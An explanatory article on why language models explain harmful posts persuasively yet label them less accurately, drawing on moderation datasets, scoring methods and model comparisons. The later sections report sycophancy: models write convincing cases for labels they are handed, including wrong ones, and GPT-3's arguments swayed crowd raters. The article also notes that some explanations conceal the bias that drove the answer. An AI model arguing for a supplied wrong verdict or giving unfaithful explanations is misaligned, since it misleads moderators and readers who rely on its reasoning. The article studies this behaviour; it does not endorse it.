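# Why language models can explain harmful content well and still label it poorly

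## Labelling harmful text, explaining it, and measuring each

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given, can label a post, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful", and explain briefly in writing why it is or is not harmful. The explanations are usually fluent and often persuasive, but the labels agree with human judgement less well than a reader of the explanations might expect.

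An invented post about people from an imaginary country reads, "A Ruritanian family has moved in next door. Time to count the spoons." A user asks a model what is objectionable about it. The model answers that counting the spoons hints at theft, and that the joke relies on a stereotype of Ruritanians as thieves because the writer mentions nothing about the neighbours except their nationality. Most careful readers would accept that answer. In a separate request, the user asks only whether the post is hateful, and the model outputs "not hateful", although human labellers had marked it as hateful.

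### Terms and datasets

Harmful content is text or images that a dataset or policy counts as toxic, hateful or abusive. Toxicity is the loosest of these terms. In *SMARTER*, a study of training models to label and explain together, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) note that its definition varies by platform and includes anything from cyberbullying to racism. Hate speech is narrower. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) define it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Protected groups are those defined by race, religion, sex, disability and similar characteristics. Under this definition, "You make me sick", said to one person, is abuse but not hate speech. "Artists are parasites to our society" is not hate speech either, because a profession is not a protected characteristic.

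Implicit hate conveys the same hostility without slurs or open threats. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution, that disparages a protected group or person. One example is a tweet lamenting that Disney "will be forced into hiring Americans". Knowing that a hate group posted it, ElSherief and colleagues read it as a complaint about non-white employees. The spoons post is similarly indirect, since no single word in it is offensive.

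Much of the research relies on four datasets:

- **HateXplain**: Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, and three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each one as hate, offensive or normal.
- **Latent Hatred**: this set holds 19,112 tweets from the accounts of US hate groups, which Mechanical Turk workers labelled as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and whose implicit cases trained research assistants then sorted into six finer categories.
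- **HateCheck**: the researchers wrote and labelled 3,728 short test cases themselves, each probing one of 29 specific abilities, and ten trained annotators checked the labels.
- **Hateful Memes**: Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, assembled 10,000 images with captions, which trained annotators from an outside company labelled as hateful or not, with experts settling the disputed cases.

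In Hateful Memes, the harm often comes from the combination of image and caption. Kiela and colleagues give the example of "love the way you smell today", which is harmless over a picture of roses but mean over a picture of a skunk. For many memes, they added a nearly identical one with the opposite label, so that a model cannot succeed by reading the caption alone.

Annotators agreed much more on some datasets than on others. On HateCheck their agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Röttger and colleagues had left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and they dropped test cases on which the annotators split. On HateXplain the score, computed with a slightly different formula, was 0.46. On Latent Hatred all three workers chose the same label for only 45.6% of the tweets. A model that disagrees with a HateCheck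 label is therefore very probably wrong, while disagreement with a HateXplain label is weaker evidence of a mistake.

### Ways of asking a model

In zero-shot use, the model receives instructions, and perhaps definitions of the categories, but no labelled examples. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains some labelled examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model reproduces the labels of a set of examples. Researchers also call fine-tuning "few-shot" when the training set is very small. Nghiem and colleagues put 16 examples per category into the prompts of commercial models, and they fine-tuned smaller open models on between 16 and 256 examples per category. For comparison, they fine-tuned a small language model on the whole training set to produce a trained classifier. The commercial models, used zero-shot, still trailed this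 classifier on some of the datasets.

The format of the request can also affect the label. In direct labelling, the model outputs only the label. In explain-then-label, it writes an explanation first and then the label. Because a language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, the explanation can change the label.

In a label-given explanation, the prompt contains the label and the model only has to justify it. Nghiem and colleagues supply the post, one label and the definition of that label, and ask why the post should receive it. *HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024), an earlier project that built a training set of explanations, also supplied notes by the human annotators and ended the prompt with the opening words of the answer: "This post should be labelled as 'Not Hate' because".

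A good explanation produced in this way shows that the model can argue for a label it was given, which is a different skill from finding the label. Nghiem and colleagues deliberately put wrong labels into the same template to collect justifications of them as negative examples for training. Everyday questions can also supply the label. Someone who asks "What is objectionable about this post?" implies that something is, so the user in the spoons example had given away most of the answer.

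### Scoring labels

Accuracy, the share of posts with the correct label, is a poor guide when one category is rare. Precision and recall look at one category at a time. For the hateful category, precision is the share of posts flagged as hateful that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

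A category's F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

Suppose that 20 of 100 posts are hateful and a model calls every post harmless. Its accuracy is 80%. It finds no hateful posts, so its F1 for that category is 0. For the harmless category, precision is 80/100 and recall is 80/80, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The macro-F1 is the average of 0 and 0.89, or 0.44. A second model flags 30 posts, of which 15 are hateful. It makes 5 misses and 15 false alarms, so its accuracy is also 80%. Its F1 scores are 0.60 for hateful posts and 0.87 for harmless ones, and its macro-F1 is 0.73. A moderator would find the two models very different, even though their accuracy is the same.

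Macro-F1 scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. When categories are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 with two categories, 0.33 with three and 0.17 with six. A score of 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, but respectable on the six fine-grained categories of implicit hate.

### Scoring explanations

There is no equally settled measure for explanations. The most direct method is to ask people to judge them. In *ExPO-HM*, a study of models that explain hateful memes before labelling them, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked three raters per meme whether the label followed from the explanation and how helpful the explanation was on a scale from 0 to 4. For a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the label followed from the explanation in 96% of cases, but average helpfulness was only 1.6. Nghiem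 and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to pick the better of two explanations. That procedure ranks two models but doesn't show whether either explains well.

A cheaper method compares the model's text with one a person wrote. ElSherief and colleagues had annotators write what each implicitly hateful tweet implies, trained models to do the same, and scored the results with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences two texts share, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. They warn that the scores may be too low, since different words can carry the same meaning. For the spoons post, "people from that country steal" shares no words with the reference "Ruritanians are thieves", while the wrong answer "Ruritanians are not thieves" contains all its words. BERTScore, a later measure, compares words by numerical representations of their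 meaning. Mei and colleagues found it less sensitive than other methods to differences between systems.

The third option is to use a model as judge. Mei and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, a human explanation and a model's explanation of the same meme, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. Their best system scored highest under every judge they tried, but the scores themselves depended heavily on the judge. The same explanations averaged 5.0 with GPT-5 and 7.0 with Gemma-3, an open model from Google. Such scores can therefore rank systems, but they are a poor measure of how good an explanation is in absolute terms. The human reference texts also cover only hateful memes, so the scores don't measure how well models explain harmless ones.

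The explanation scores in these tests also partly measure labelling, which makes them harder to compare with label scores. The judge saw the label that the model had chosen, and one version of the prompt let it award at most 2 points if that label was wrong, however good the explanation.

It is also easy to mistake what all these methods measure. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output). They argue that human ratings can capture only plausibility, because people cannot see the process and would not need the explanation if they understood it.

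Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the input. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changes one concept in a question at a time and compares the concepts that affect the model's answer with those the explanation presents as influential. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the bias that had affected the answer. In the spoons example, one could replace "Ruritanian" with "new". If the model's label stayed the same, nationality probably did little to determine it, even if the explanation refers to stereotypes. Mathew and colleagues use a similar test for classifiers that mark the important words in a post. They delete the marked words and measure how far the probability of the chosen label falls. A fall from 0.90 to 0.40 gives a score of 0.50, and a higher score means that the marked words mattered more.

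Correctness is separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning by the researcher Camburu against confusing a faithful explanation with one that gives the right arguments for the task. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing with regard to the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct, so a persuasive case for a wrong label is still plausible. A model can also give a correct account of a post even if that account played no part in how it chose the label.

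### The loose claim and the strict claim

"Models explain harmful content better than they label it" can mean two things. The loose claim is that explanation scores are higher on average than label scores, which often come from different studies. The strict claim is that the same model explains a post correctly but labels that post wrongly.

The loose claim is easier to support but harder to interpret, because explanation and labelling scores have no common unit. The best system of Mei and colleagues earned 6.2 out of 10 for its explanations and a macro-F1 of 0.81 for its labels on Hateful Memes, but we cannot tell from these scores which it does better. The conditions may also differ. The crowdworkers in the study by Nghiem and colleagues read explanations written with the correct label supplied, whereas the macro-F1 scores come from models that had to find the label. Averages do not always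 favour explanation, either. On HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues found that their best labeller, a version of the language model BERT, matched human choices of which words to mark less closely than a simpler network that labelled less well.

If a model explains 80 of 100 posts correctly and labels 60 of the same 100 correctly, then between 20 and 40 posts have a correct explanation and a wrong label. The minimum of 20 no longer holds if the two figures come from different sets of posts. A model that scores 80 on both tasks could still have up to 20 such posts, so the strict claim can be true of a model whose averages show no gap.

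Testing it means grading both outputs for every post and counting the results in four cells, which the spoons post can illustrate.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation right** | "It hints that Ruritanians steal." Hateful. | "It hints that Ruritanians steal." Not hateful. **(the strict claim)** |
| **Explanation wrong** | "'Ruritanian' is a slur." Hateful. | "The writer is short of cutlery." Not hateful. |

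The count depends on how the graders work. They should not see the label, and they should grade the explanation's account of what the post means, apart from its verdict. If an explanation must support the right verdict to count as right, the top right cell will be almost empty under explain-then-label, because models seldom contradict themselves within one answer. Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check their fine-tuned models for this and found contradictions between explanation and label in 0.4% to 3.6% of cases, depending on model and dataset. In a typical contradiction, Llama's output described something negative or offensive in the post and then ended in "Normal". That is close to the strict claim, although the check tested for consistency, not whether "Normal" was the wrong label. Asking for the label and explanation separately leaves more room for a mismatch, provided the request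 for the explanation does not reveal the answer.

The right-hand column also needs care, because a label there is "wrong" only in the sense that it differs from the dataset's. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a classifier that disagreed with HateXplain on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in the field reread those posts and judged 335 of them (56%) to be problematic cases, including posts marked "Normal" that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the figure does not estimate the error rate in HateXplain as a whole. Without a second reading of the posts in the right-hand column, however, some that the model had explained and labelled correctly would be counted in favour of the strict claim.

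## How zero-shot labels compare with those of trained classifiers

Early large language models were weak judges of toxicity. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of DeepMind's language model Gopher on CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. With 20 labelled examples in the prompt, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gopher therefore put roughly one pair in four in the wrong order. A different cut-off between "toxic" and "harmless" could not have improved this figure, because AUC depends only on the ranking.

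Trained classifiers did far better. Rae and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.97 for the Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, although that figure comes from Perspective's own evaluation, which used a different test.

DeepMind had not trained Gopher to follow instructions, and current models are far more capable, but they still agree only modestly with the CivilComments crowd. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million of the comments. The crowd had called 7.6% of them toxic, while Haiku flagged 22%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. To correct for this difference in strictness, Yue and Vance also had Haiku rate each comment in the smaller sample from 0 to 100, and counted only its highest-rated comments as toxic, matching the number the crowd had called toxic. Agreement, corrected for chance, was still only 0.31.

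Haiku therefore ranks the comments differently from the crowd, as well as using a different threshold. Part of the difference arises because Haiku is much more likely to flag comments that use the word "you" repeatedly. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word and 51% of those with four or more uses of it, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Most comments had only four raters, who often disagreed, so even an excellent labeller would fall well short of perfect agreement with the crowd.

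### The same datasets with and without training

Nghiem and colleagues compare models more directly, by testing them all on the same posts. Their trained classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model that processes text but does not generate it. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, both with training on all the labels and without any training on the task. The scores are macro-F1.

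| | HateXplain (3 categories) | Latent Hate (3 categories) | Implicit Hate (6 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on all labels | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on all labels | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1, 16 examples per category | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-chat, zero-shot | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
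| GPT-5-chat, 16 examples per category | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The shortfall is largest on HateXplain, where GPT-5-chat trails ModernBERT by 14 points. The test set held 1,200 posts, so chance accounts for perhaps only three points either way. On the six categories of implicit hate, the commercial models trail by six or seven points. On Latent Hate, GPT-4.1 comes within one point of ModernBERT, which is effectively a tie. This may be due more to the dataset than to GPT-4.1, because the dataset's annotators often disagreed and even a classifier trained on thousands of their labels reached only 0.61.

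The two Llama rows are the most informative because they show the same model with and without training on the labels. Training added 20 points on HateXplain, 9 on Latent Hate and 35 on Implicit Hate, and lifted Llama above GPT-5-chat on all three tasks.

Missing definitions cannot explain the gap, because both classification prompts in the appendix list every category with its definition from the original dataset. One prompt asks only for a label. The other, which the study uses as its standard, asks for a step-by-step explanation first, so the commercial models' scores probably come from that prompt. If so, these models fell short even though they wrote out their reasons before choosing a label.

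Labelled examples in the prompt were an unreliable substitute for training. Nghiem and colleagues tried adding 16 examples per category with four models on the three tasks, and the score fell in seven of the twelve combinations. On Implicit Hate, where the prompt held 96 examples, all four models did worse. Scores also depended heavily on which examples were used. GPT-4.1's score on that task ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 across three random draws. Examples helped three of the four models on Latent Hate, where GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than both fully trained classifiers.

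### GPT-6 on four datasets

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) repeats the comparison with newer models in HateDecide, an evaluation from October 2026. HateDecide was designed mainly to test decision models, which receive a text, a question and a list of possible answers and return one of those answers. It also includes two general language models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and two trained classifiers. The classifiers are DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and a logistic regression on words and short character sequences, a technique much older than language models.

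The OpenAI models received each dataset's definition of hate speech and returned only a label, with reasoning switched off. Their scores may therefore understate how well they label when they reason first.

Two of the four datasets are new to this comparison. Dynamic consists of texts that annotators wrote over four rounds to fool hate speech classifiers. MHS (Measuring Hate Speech) contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. All four tests are binary, so "offensive" and "normal" posts in HateXplain both count as not hateful.

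| Dataset | Texts | DistilBERT trained on the same dataset | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Test cases by researchers | No training set exists | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| Dynamic | Written to fool classifiers | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.897 |
| HateXplain | Real posts | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.677 | 0.776 |
| MHS | Real comments | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.691 | 0.682 |

On Dynamic, GPT-6 Sol beats a classifier trained on that dataset by nine points, although trained classifiers usually do better. It trails such classifiers by a few points on HateXplain and by 12 or more on MHS. On MHS, Sol also scored slightly below Luna, even though Sol is newer and more expensive.

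False alarms account for much of the shortfall on HateXplain. Luna found 94% of the posts labeled hateful, but only 49% of the posts it flagged had that label. It must have flagged around 1,140 of the 1,924 test posts, although only 594 were labeled hateful. Sol found fewer of the hateful posts, 78%, but 64% of its flags matched the dataset's labels.

The result on MHS does not apply to all zero-shot labelling. Decider, a decision model with only two billion parameters, scored 0.801 there without training on the task, about the same as DistilBERT. But it scored only 0.586 on Dynamic, so its MHS score does not show that it is better at labelling hate speech overall. The definitions did not reliably help either. Among the models that Paschalides and colleagues tested with and without them, significant falls in agreement with the labels were as common as significant rises.

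On 1,000 HateXplain posts, using the dataset's original three categories, Sol scored 0.604, DistilBERT 0.629 and logistic regression 0.639. Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful and 14% as normal, so it usually detected a problem but often chose too serious a category.

The shortfall on three-category HateXplain is about three points here, compared with 14 in the earlier figures, but most of that difference comes from the classifiers. GPT-6 Sol scored only about four points higher than GPT-5-chat, while DistilBERT, trained on just 5,000 posts, scored seven points lower than ModernBERT. The two studies also used different test posts. A fair comparison would need GPT-6 and a fully trained ModernBERT tested on the same sample.

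### The home advantage of trained classifiers

A trained classifier has an advantage when it is tested on the dataset that supplied its training examples. The test posts come from the same websites through the same collection method, and the same pool of annotators labelled them. The classifier can learn these annotators' habits, including ones that no written definition mentions, and accidental patterns in how the posts were collected.

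Suppose researchers gathered most of their posts about Ruritanians from a hostile forum, so that 90% of the posts containing "Ruritanian" are hateful. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of hate will do well on test posts from this collection, but it will also flag a Ruritanian soup recipe on another website. A zero-shot model has not learned this pattern, so it will score lower on the test posts but will not flag the recipe just for containing the word.

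Paschalides and colleagues measured the advantage by applying each classifier, unchanged, to the other datasets. They first removed training texts that were copies or small variations of test texts, which made up 14.7% of Dynamic's training set. DistilBERT trained on HateXplain fell to 0.461 on Dynamic and 0.334 on HateCheck. Trained on MHS, it fell to 0.429 and 0.273, a loss of up to 54 points. Labeling every HateCheck case harmless would score 0.24. The only transfer that went well was from Dynamic to HateCheck, where the classifier scored 0.845. Both datasets consist of texts that people wrote to probe classifiers.

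The datasets differ in definitions, sources and annotators all at once, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to these losses. The losses do show that DistilBERT's 0.80 measures how well it reproduces one dataset's labels. That is the relevant score for a platform that has thousands of decisions by its own moderators, because it wants a classifier that applies its own standards. A platform without such labels would have to use a classifier trained on another dataset, and GPT-6 Sol beats every such classifier by a wide margin on Dynamic and HateCheck.

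Results are similar for ready-made classifiers, which developers release for general use. *PersonaHate* (2026), a study that trains classifiers on machine-written posts, compares four ready-made classifiers with six commercial language models on four datasets. It reports F1 for the hateful category alone, so its scores are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores above. Averaged over the datasets, the best ready-made classifier, Cardiff-RoBERTa, scored 78.5 out of 100. The commercial models ranged from 73.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 80.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 78.6. The ready-made classifiers had not been trained on data like that in every dataset, and the best of them scored about as well as the language models. Newer and larger language models were not consistently better, since the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 79.7.

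The averages hide large differences between datasets. On HateXplain, the commercial models scored between 79 and 88, and the ready-made classifiers between 64 and 72. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, language models did worst on this dataset. *PersonaHate* differed from that study in that most of its classifiers had not been trained on HateXplain and it left out all posts labelled "offensive", which removed the distinction that GPT-6 Sol handled worst. On the Davidson set of tweets, Cardiff-RoBERTa scored 90.8 and no commercial model exceeded 83. Cardiff-RoBERTa's developers had trained it on 13 collections of English hate speech, some of which may overlap with the Davidson set.

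*PersonaHate* also includes a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on posts that language models wrote and labelled, without any human labels from the four datasets. It averaged 77.5, about one point below Claude Opus 4.6, and processed posts 96 times as fast. A small classifier can thus learn to do this task almost as well as a large model. The large advantage that trained classifiers have elsewhere must come mainly from the particular labels they learned, because small models are not inherently better at classification.

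Trained classifiers can also perform poorly when the question differs from the one they were trained on. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested five versions of Detoxify, a widely used toxicity classifier, on the offensive and normal posts in HateXplain, a dataset none of them had been trained on. Their accuracy on this two-way classification was between 58% and 60%.

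### Why constructed tests favour language models

HateCheck, by contrast, favors zero-shot models. Its short test cases follow one explicit definition and leave out disputed examples, so a model that reads accurately and has the definition in its prompt should make few mistakes. Posts from Twitter or Gab are harder to label because they refer to events and earlier messages that the reader cannot see, and the annotators may have guessed at the meaning too.

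Constructed tests also concentrate on the known weaknesses of trained classifiers. HateCheck includes posts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, and a system that reacts to individual words will flag them. Dynamic collected texts that had fooled a classifier of its day, so the texts were not selected for being hard for GPT-6. HateBenchSet, a set of posts written by language models, also fits this pattern. In *PersonaHate*, all six commercial models scored between 87 and 89 on it, against 75 to 83 for the ready-made classifiers.

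The proportion of hateful texts, 69% in HateCheck and 24% in MHS, also affects the scores. A model might catch 95% of hateful texts and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones on both datasets. On HateCheck, 91% of its flags would be correct and its macro-F1 would be 0.88. On MHS, those figures would drop to 61% and 0.81 because a larger share of the texts are harmless and could be wrongly flagged. Real platforms usually resemble MHS more than HateCheck in this respect.

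The language models may also have seen the test cases, with their labels, during training. HateCheck has been public for years, and Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such exposure. But exposure alone does not explain the pattern well, because HateXplain has been public for just as long and GPT-6 Sol scores 20 points lower on it.

### Specialised language and local rules

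The shortfall can be much larger in a specialised setting. Programmers who work on shared software review each other's code in writing, and some of their comments are toxic. Zhuo, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Combating Toxic Language*, ran three language models on 19,651 such comments, of which about 19% had a toxic label. They scored the toxic category separately:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
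| ToxiCR, trained on code reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-chat, zero-shot | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, zero-shot | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1 missed four out of five toxic comments. Its accuracy was 82%, but labelling every comment harmless would have been 81% accurate. Giving the models six labelled examples from a different dataset lowered the F1 score of all three.

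These errors are the opposite of those on HateXplain and CivilComments, where the models flagged too much. The comments that every model missed, such as "yeah that sucked, fixed. Done." and "confused the hell out of me", help to explain why. Few people would call these remarks toxic in ordinary conversation. Zhuo and colleagues adopted a definition that counts any swearing or cursing as toxic, but they asked the models only about "rude, offensive, or disrespectful language". ToxiCR had learned the stricter convention from its training labels, while the language models were never given it. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

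The models in that study are no longer current, and the other evidence from this field does not settle how newer ones would do. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on a larger set of code review comments. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97 for the toxic category and outperformed zero-shot GPT-4o, which is also an older model. It still mistook technical terms for profanity and missed mockery and passive aggression.

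Online communities with their own rules pose a similar problem. PluRule, a benchmark drawn from the discussion site Reddit, pairs a comment that broke a community's rule with one from the same discussion that did not. The model must name the broken rule or answer "none". Always answering "none" scores 50%. In the results that Mazzoni and Failla reproduce, GPT-5.2 scored between 54% and 58%, depending on its settings and how much of the discussion it was given. When it was given only the comment, it identified the correct rule for about 40% of the violations.

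Adding moderators' past decisions to the written rules can improve a model's labels. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev, a commercial decision model, the full list of rules, then added the five most similar comments that moderators of the same community had already judged. Jev's score rose from 53% to 65% in the six largest communities, and from 48% to 54% on the benchmark's official test set, where there were fewer past cases to draw on. These examples may have helped more than the random ones in Nghiem and colleagues' prompts because they resembled the comment being judged. The benefit also depends on the model, since a second decision model, Laya, gained almost nothing from the same method.

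New topics test every system on unfamiliar material. *PersonaHate* used a benchmark covering six subjects that became prominent after the older datasets appeared, including vaccines, face masks and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The two ready-made classifiers scored 61 and 63, while GPT-4o-mini scored 70, the best result among the commercial models. Of the posts labelled hateful, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only 1% of those about the Capitol attack and 3% of those about masks, although it returned a valid answer for nearly every post.

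The researchers trained existing models further on just 540 labelled posts about the new subjects. Language models again wrote and judged the posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa rose from 61 to 73, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61 to 77, overtaking all the commercial models in the comparison.

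## How good the explanations are, with and without the label supplied

Most of the evidence that language models explain harmful content well comes from studies in which someone already knew the correct label. Some researchers told the model that a post was hateful and asked it why. Others let the model decide whether a post was hateful, but gave it only hateful posts or showed raters a human explanation before they rated the model's. These differences change what a high rating means.

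### Explanations of a label that the researchers supplied

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, on 100 tweets from HateXplain. The dataset labels half of these tweets hateful and half normal, based on a majority vote of its annotators. In separate requests, GPT-3 explained why each tweet was hateful and why it was not, so one explanation in each pair contradicted the dataset's label. A total of 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States rated the tweets and explanations on scales from 1 to 5. They did not see the dataset's label, but each explanation included a verdict on whether the tweet was hateful.

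| | Explanation argues "hateful" | Explanation argues "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets, persuasiveness | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Hateful tweets, soundness | 3.70 | 2.35 |
| Normal tweets, persuasiveness | 3.37 | 3.03 |
| Normal tweets, soundness | 3.49 | 3.14 |

GPT-3 argued unconvincingly that hateful tweets were normal. For normal tweets, however, explanations that called the tweet hateful scored higher than explanations that called it normal, including for fluency (3.91 against 3.33). Wang and colleagues point out that some of the normal tweets contain slurs, which makes a harmless reading hard to defend. The "normal" label was also uncertain. For half of these tweets, one of the three original annotators had voted "hateful", and raters who saw no explanation gave the normal tweets an average hatefulness of 3.16, slightly above the middle of the scale.

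The explanations also changed how readers rated the tweets. Explanations of why a normal tweet was hateful raised its average hatefulness rating by 0.48 points, and explanations of why a hateful tweet was not hateful lowered its average by 0.39. In one normal tweet, the writer told critics to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own posts. Three raters who saw only the tweet scored it 2, 2 and 4. Three others also read GPT-3's explanation for "hateful", which was that the tweet played down the seriousness of Nazi ideology, and scored it 4, 1 and 4. Another three read the explanation for "not hateful" and scored it 2, 1 and 1.

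Wang and colleagues report that explanations led raters to misjudge roughly 20% of tweets, meaning that the majority verdict differed from the one other raters reached without an explanation. That figure probably overstates the effect, because different people rated the tweets each time, and with only three raters per tweet some majorities would have changed anyway. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of persuasion, because they follow the direction of the explanation. The averages barely moved when raters saw both explanations side by side.

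*A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) supplies the label in a different way. It describes DetoxLLM, a system that assumes every input is toxic, explains why, and then rewrites the text without the toxicity. The explanations come from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which the researchers trained on explanations they got by giving ChatGPT toxic texts and asking why they were toxic.

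Two raters graded 100 of DetoxLLM's explanations on a four-level scale. They gave 86% the top grade for relevance, 69% for comprehensiveness and 70% for being convincing enough to make the writer change the text. These grades are good, but a model that could not tell toxic texts from harmless ones could have received them too, because the test included no harmless texts and did not require the model to label any.

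### Why a supplied label makes explaining easier

The difference between the two tasks can be written in terms of probabilities. Let x be the post, y the label and e the explanation. The argument then has four premises:

1. To justify a known label, a model must write text that is probable given both the post and the label. The relevant quantity is p(e | x, y), the probability of explanation e given x and y.
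2. To label a post, a model must choose between labels given the post alone. The relevant quantity is p(y | x).
3. The first quantity does not determine the second. A model may write a good case for "hateful" whenever someone asks for one, and still consider "not hateful" the more probable label.
4. Readers of a label-given explanation see only the case for the supplied label. They do not see which label the model would have chosen, or how well it would have argued for the other one.

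It follows that high ratings for label-given explanations are compatible with any level of labelling accuracy, including pure guessing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model assigns the spoons post a probability of 0.30 for "hateful" and 0.70 for "not hateful". If the prompt supplies the label "hateful", the model explains in 80% of its answers that the joke hints at theft by Ruritanians. If the supplied label is "not hateful", the model gives this explanation in only 10% of its answers and treats the post as a harmless joke about neighbours in the rest.

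The model wrongly answers "not hateful" when asked to label the post, but it gives the right explanation four times out of five when asked why the post is hateful. Even if further training cut the probability of "hateful" from 0.30 to 0.01, these explanations could stay just as good.

Now suppose that nobody supplies the label. The model picks one according to its own probabilities and then explains it. The probability of the right explanation is

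p(e | x) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

The same model therefore explains the post correctly in 31% of its answers instead of 80%. If the argument is right, explanations should get worse without a supplied label, mainly on posts that the model labels wrongly.

The GPT-3 study contains a rough test of the label's effect. In a third type of request, Wang and colleagues asked for the context of the tweet without saying whether it was hateful. On hateful tweets, soundness fell to 2.16, from 3.70 for explanations of the correct label, and persuasiveness fell to 1.86. Scores fell as expected, but the request also differed in asking for background instead of an argument, and many answers merely summarised the tweet.

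A supplied label does not guarantee a good explanation, because the model still has to understand the post. Some labels also seem hard for any writer to defend. For example, GPT-3's arguments that hateful tweets were innocent were weak.

### Models that argue for any label

Nghiem and colleagues collected their training examples by having models argue for every possible label of every post. HateXplain has three labels, so 100 posts yield 300 explanations, 200 of which defend a wrong label. The researchers say the method exploits sycophancy, the models' tendency to go along with whatever the user says.

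These wrong explanations are evidence that models will argue for a false label when asked. Nobody rated the explanations for quality, so the GPT-3 ratings are better evidence of how convincing such arguments can be.

Nghiem and colleagues also gave two of their fine-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller T5, the correct label for 384 HateXplain posts and asked each for an explanation. On 342 posts (89%), both models' answers kept to that label. When the same models had to find the label themselves on HateXplain's test posts, their macro-F1 scores were 0.63 and 0.60. The gap between these figures is large, but its exact size isn't meaningful because the posts and the measures differ.

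On the other 42 posts, not all the answers followed the supplied label, which Nghiem and colleagues attribute to tendencies from earlier training. The two probabilities in the argument come from the same network, and a strong bias towards one label can evidently override an instruction to justify another.

Fourteen crowdworkers then compared the two models' explanations of the 342 posts. They had no clear preference between the explanations of hateful and offensive posts, but for normal posts they preferred Llama's explanation in 73 of 98 cases. Llama was much better at explaining why a post was harmless, even though the two models labelled posts about equally well.

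Explaining why a post is harmless may be harder in general than explaining why it is hateful, because the explanation has to account for everything in the post that looks suspicious rather than point to a slur or a stereotype. GPT-3's explanations of correct labels also scored lower on normal tweets than on hateful ones. The DetoxLLM ratings cover only toxic texts, so they probably overstate how well a model would explain a realistic mixture of posts.

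### Explanations as a clue to the label

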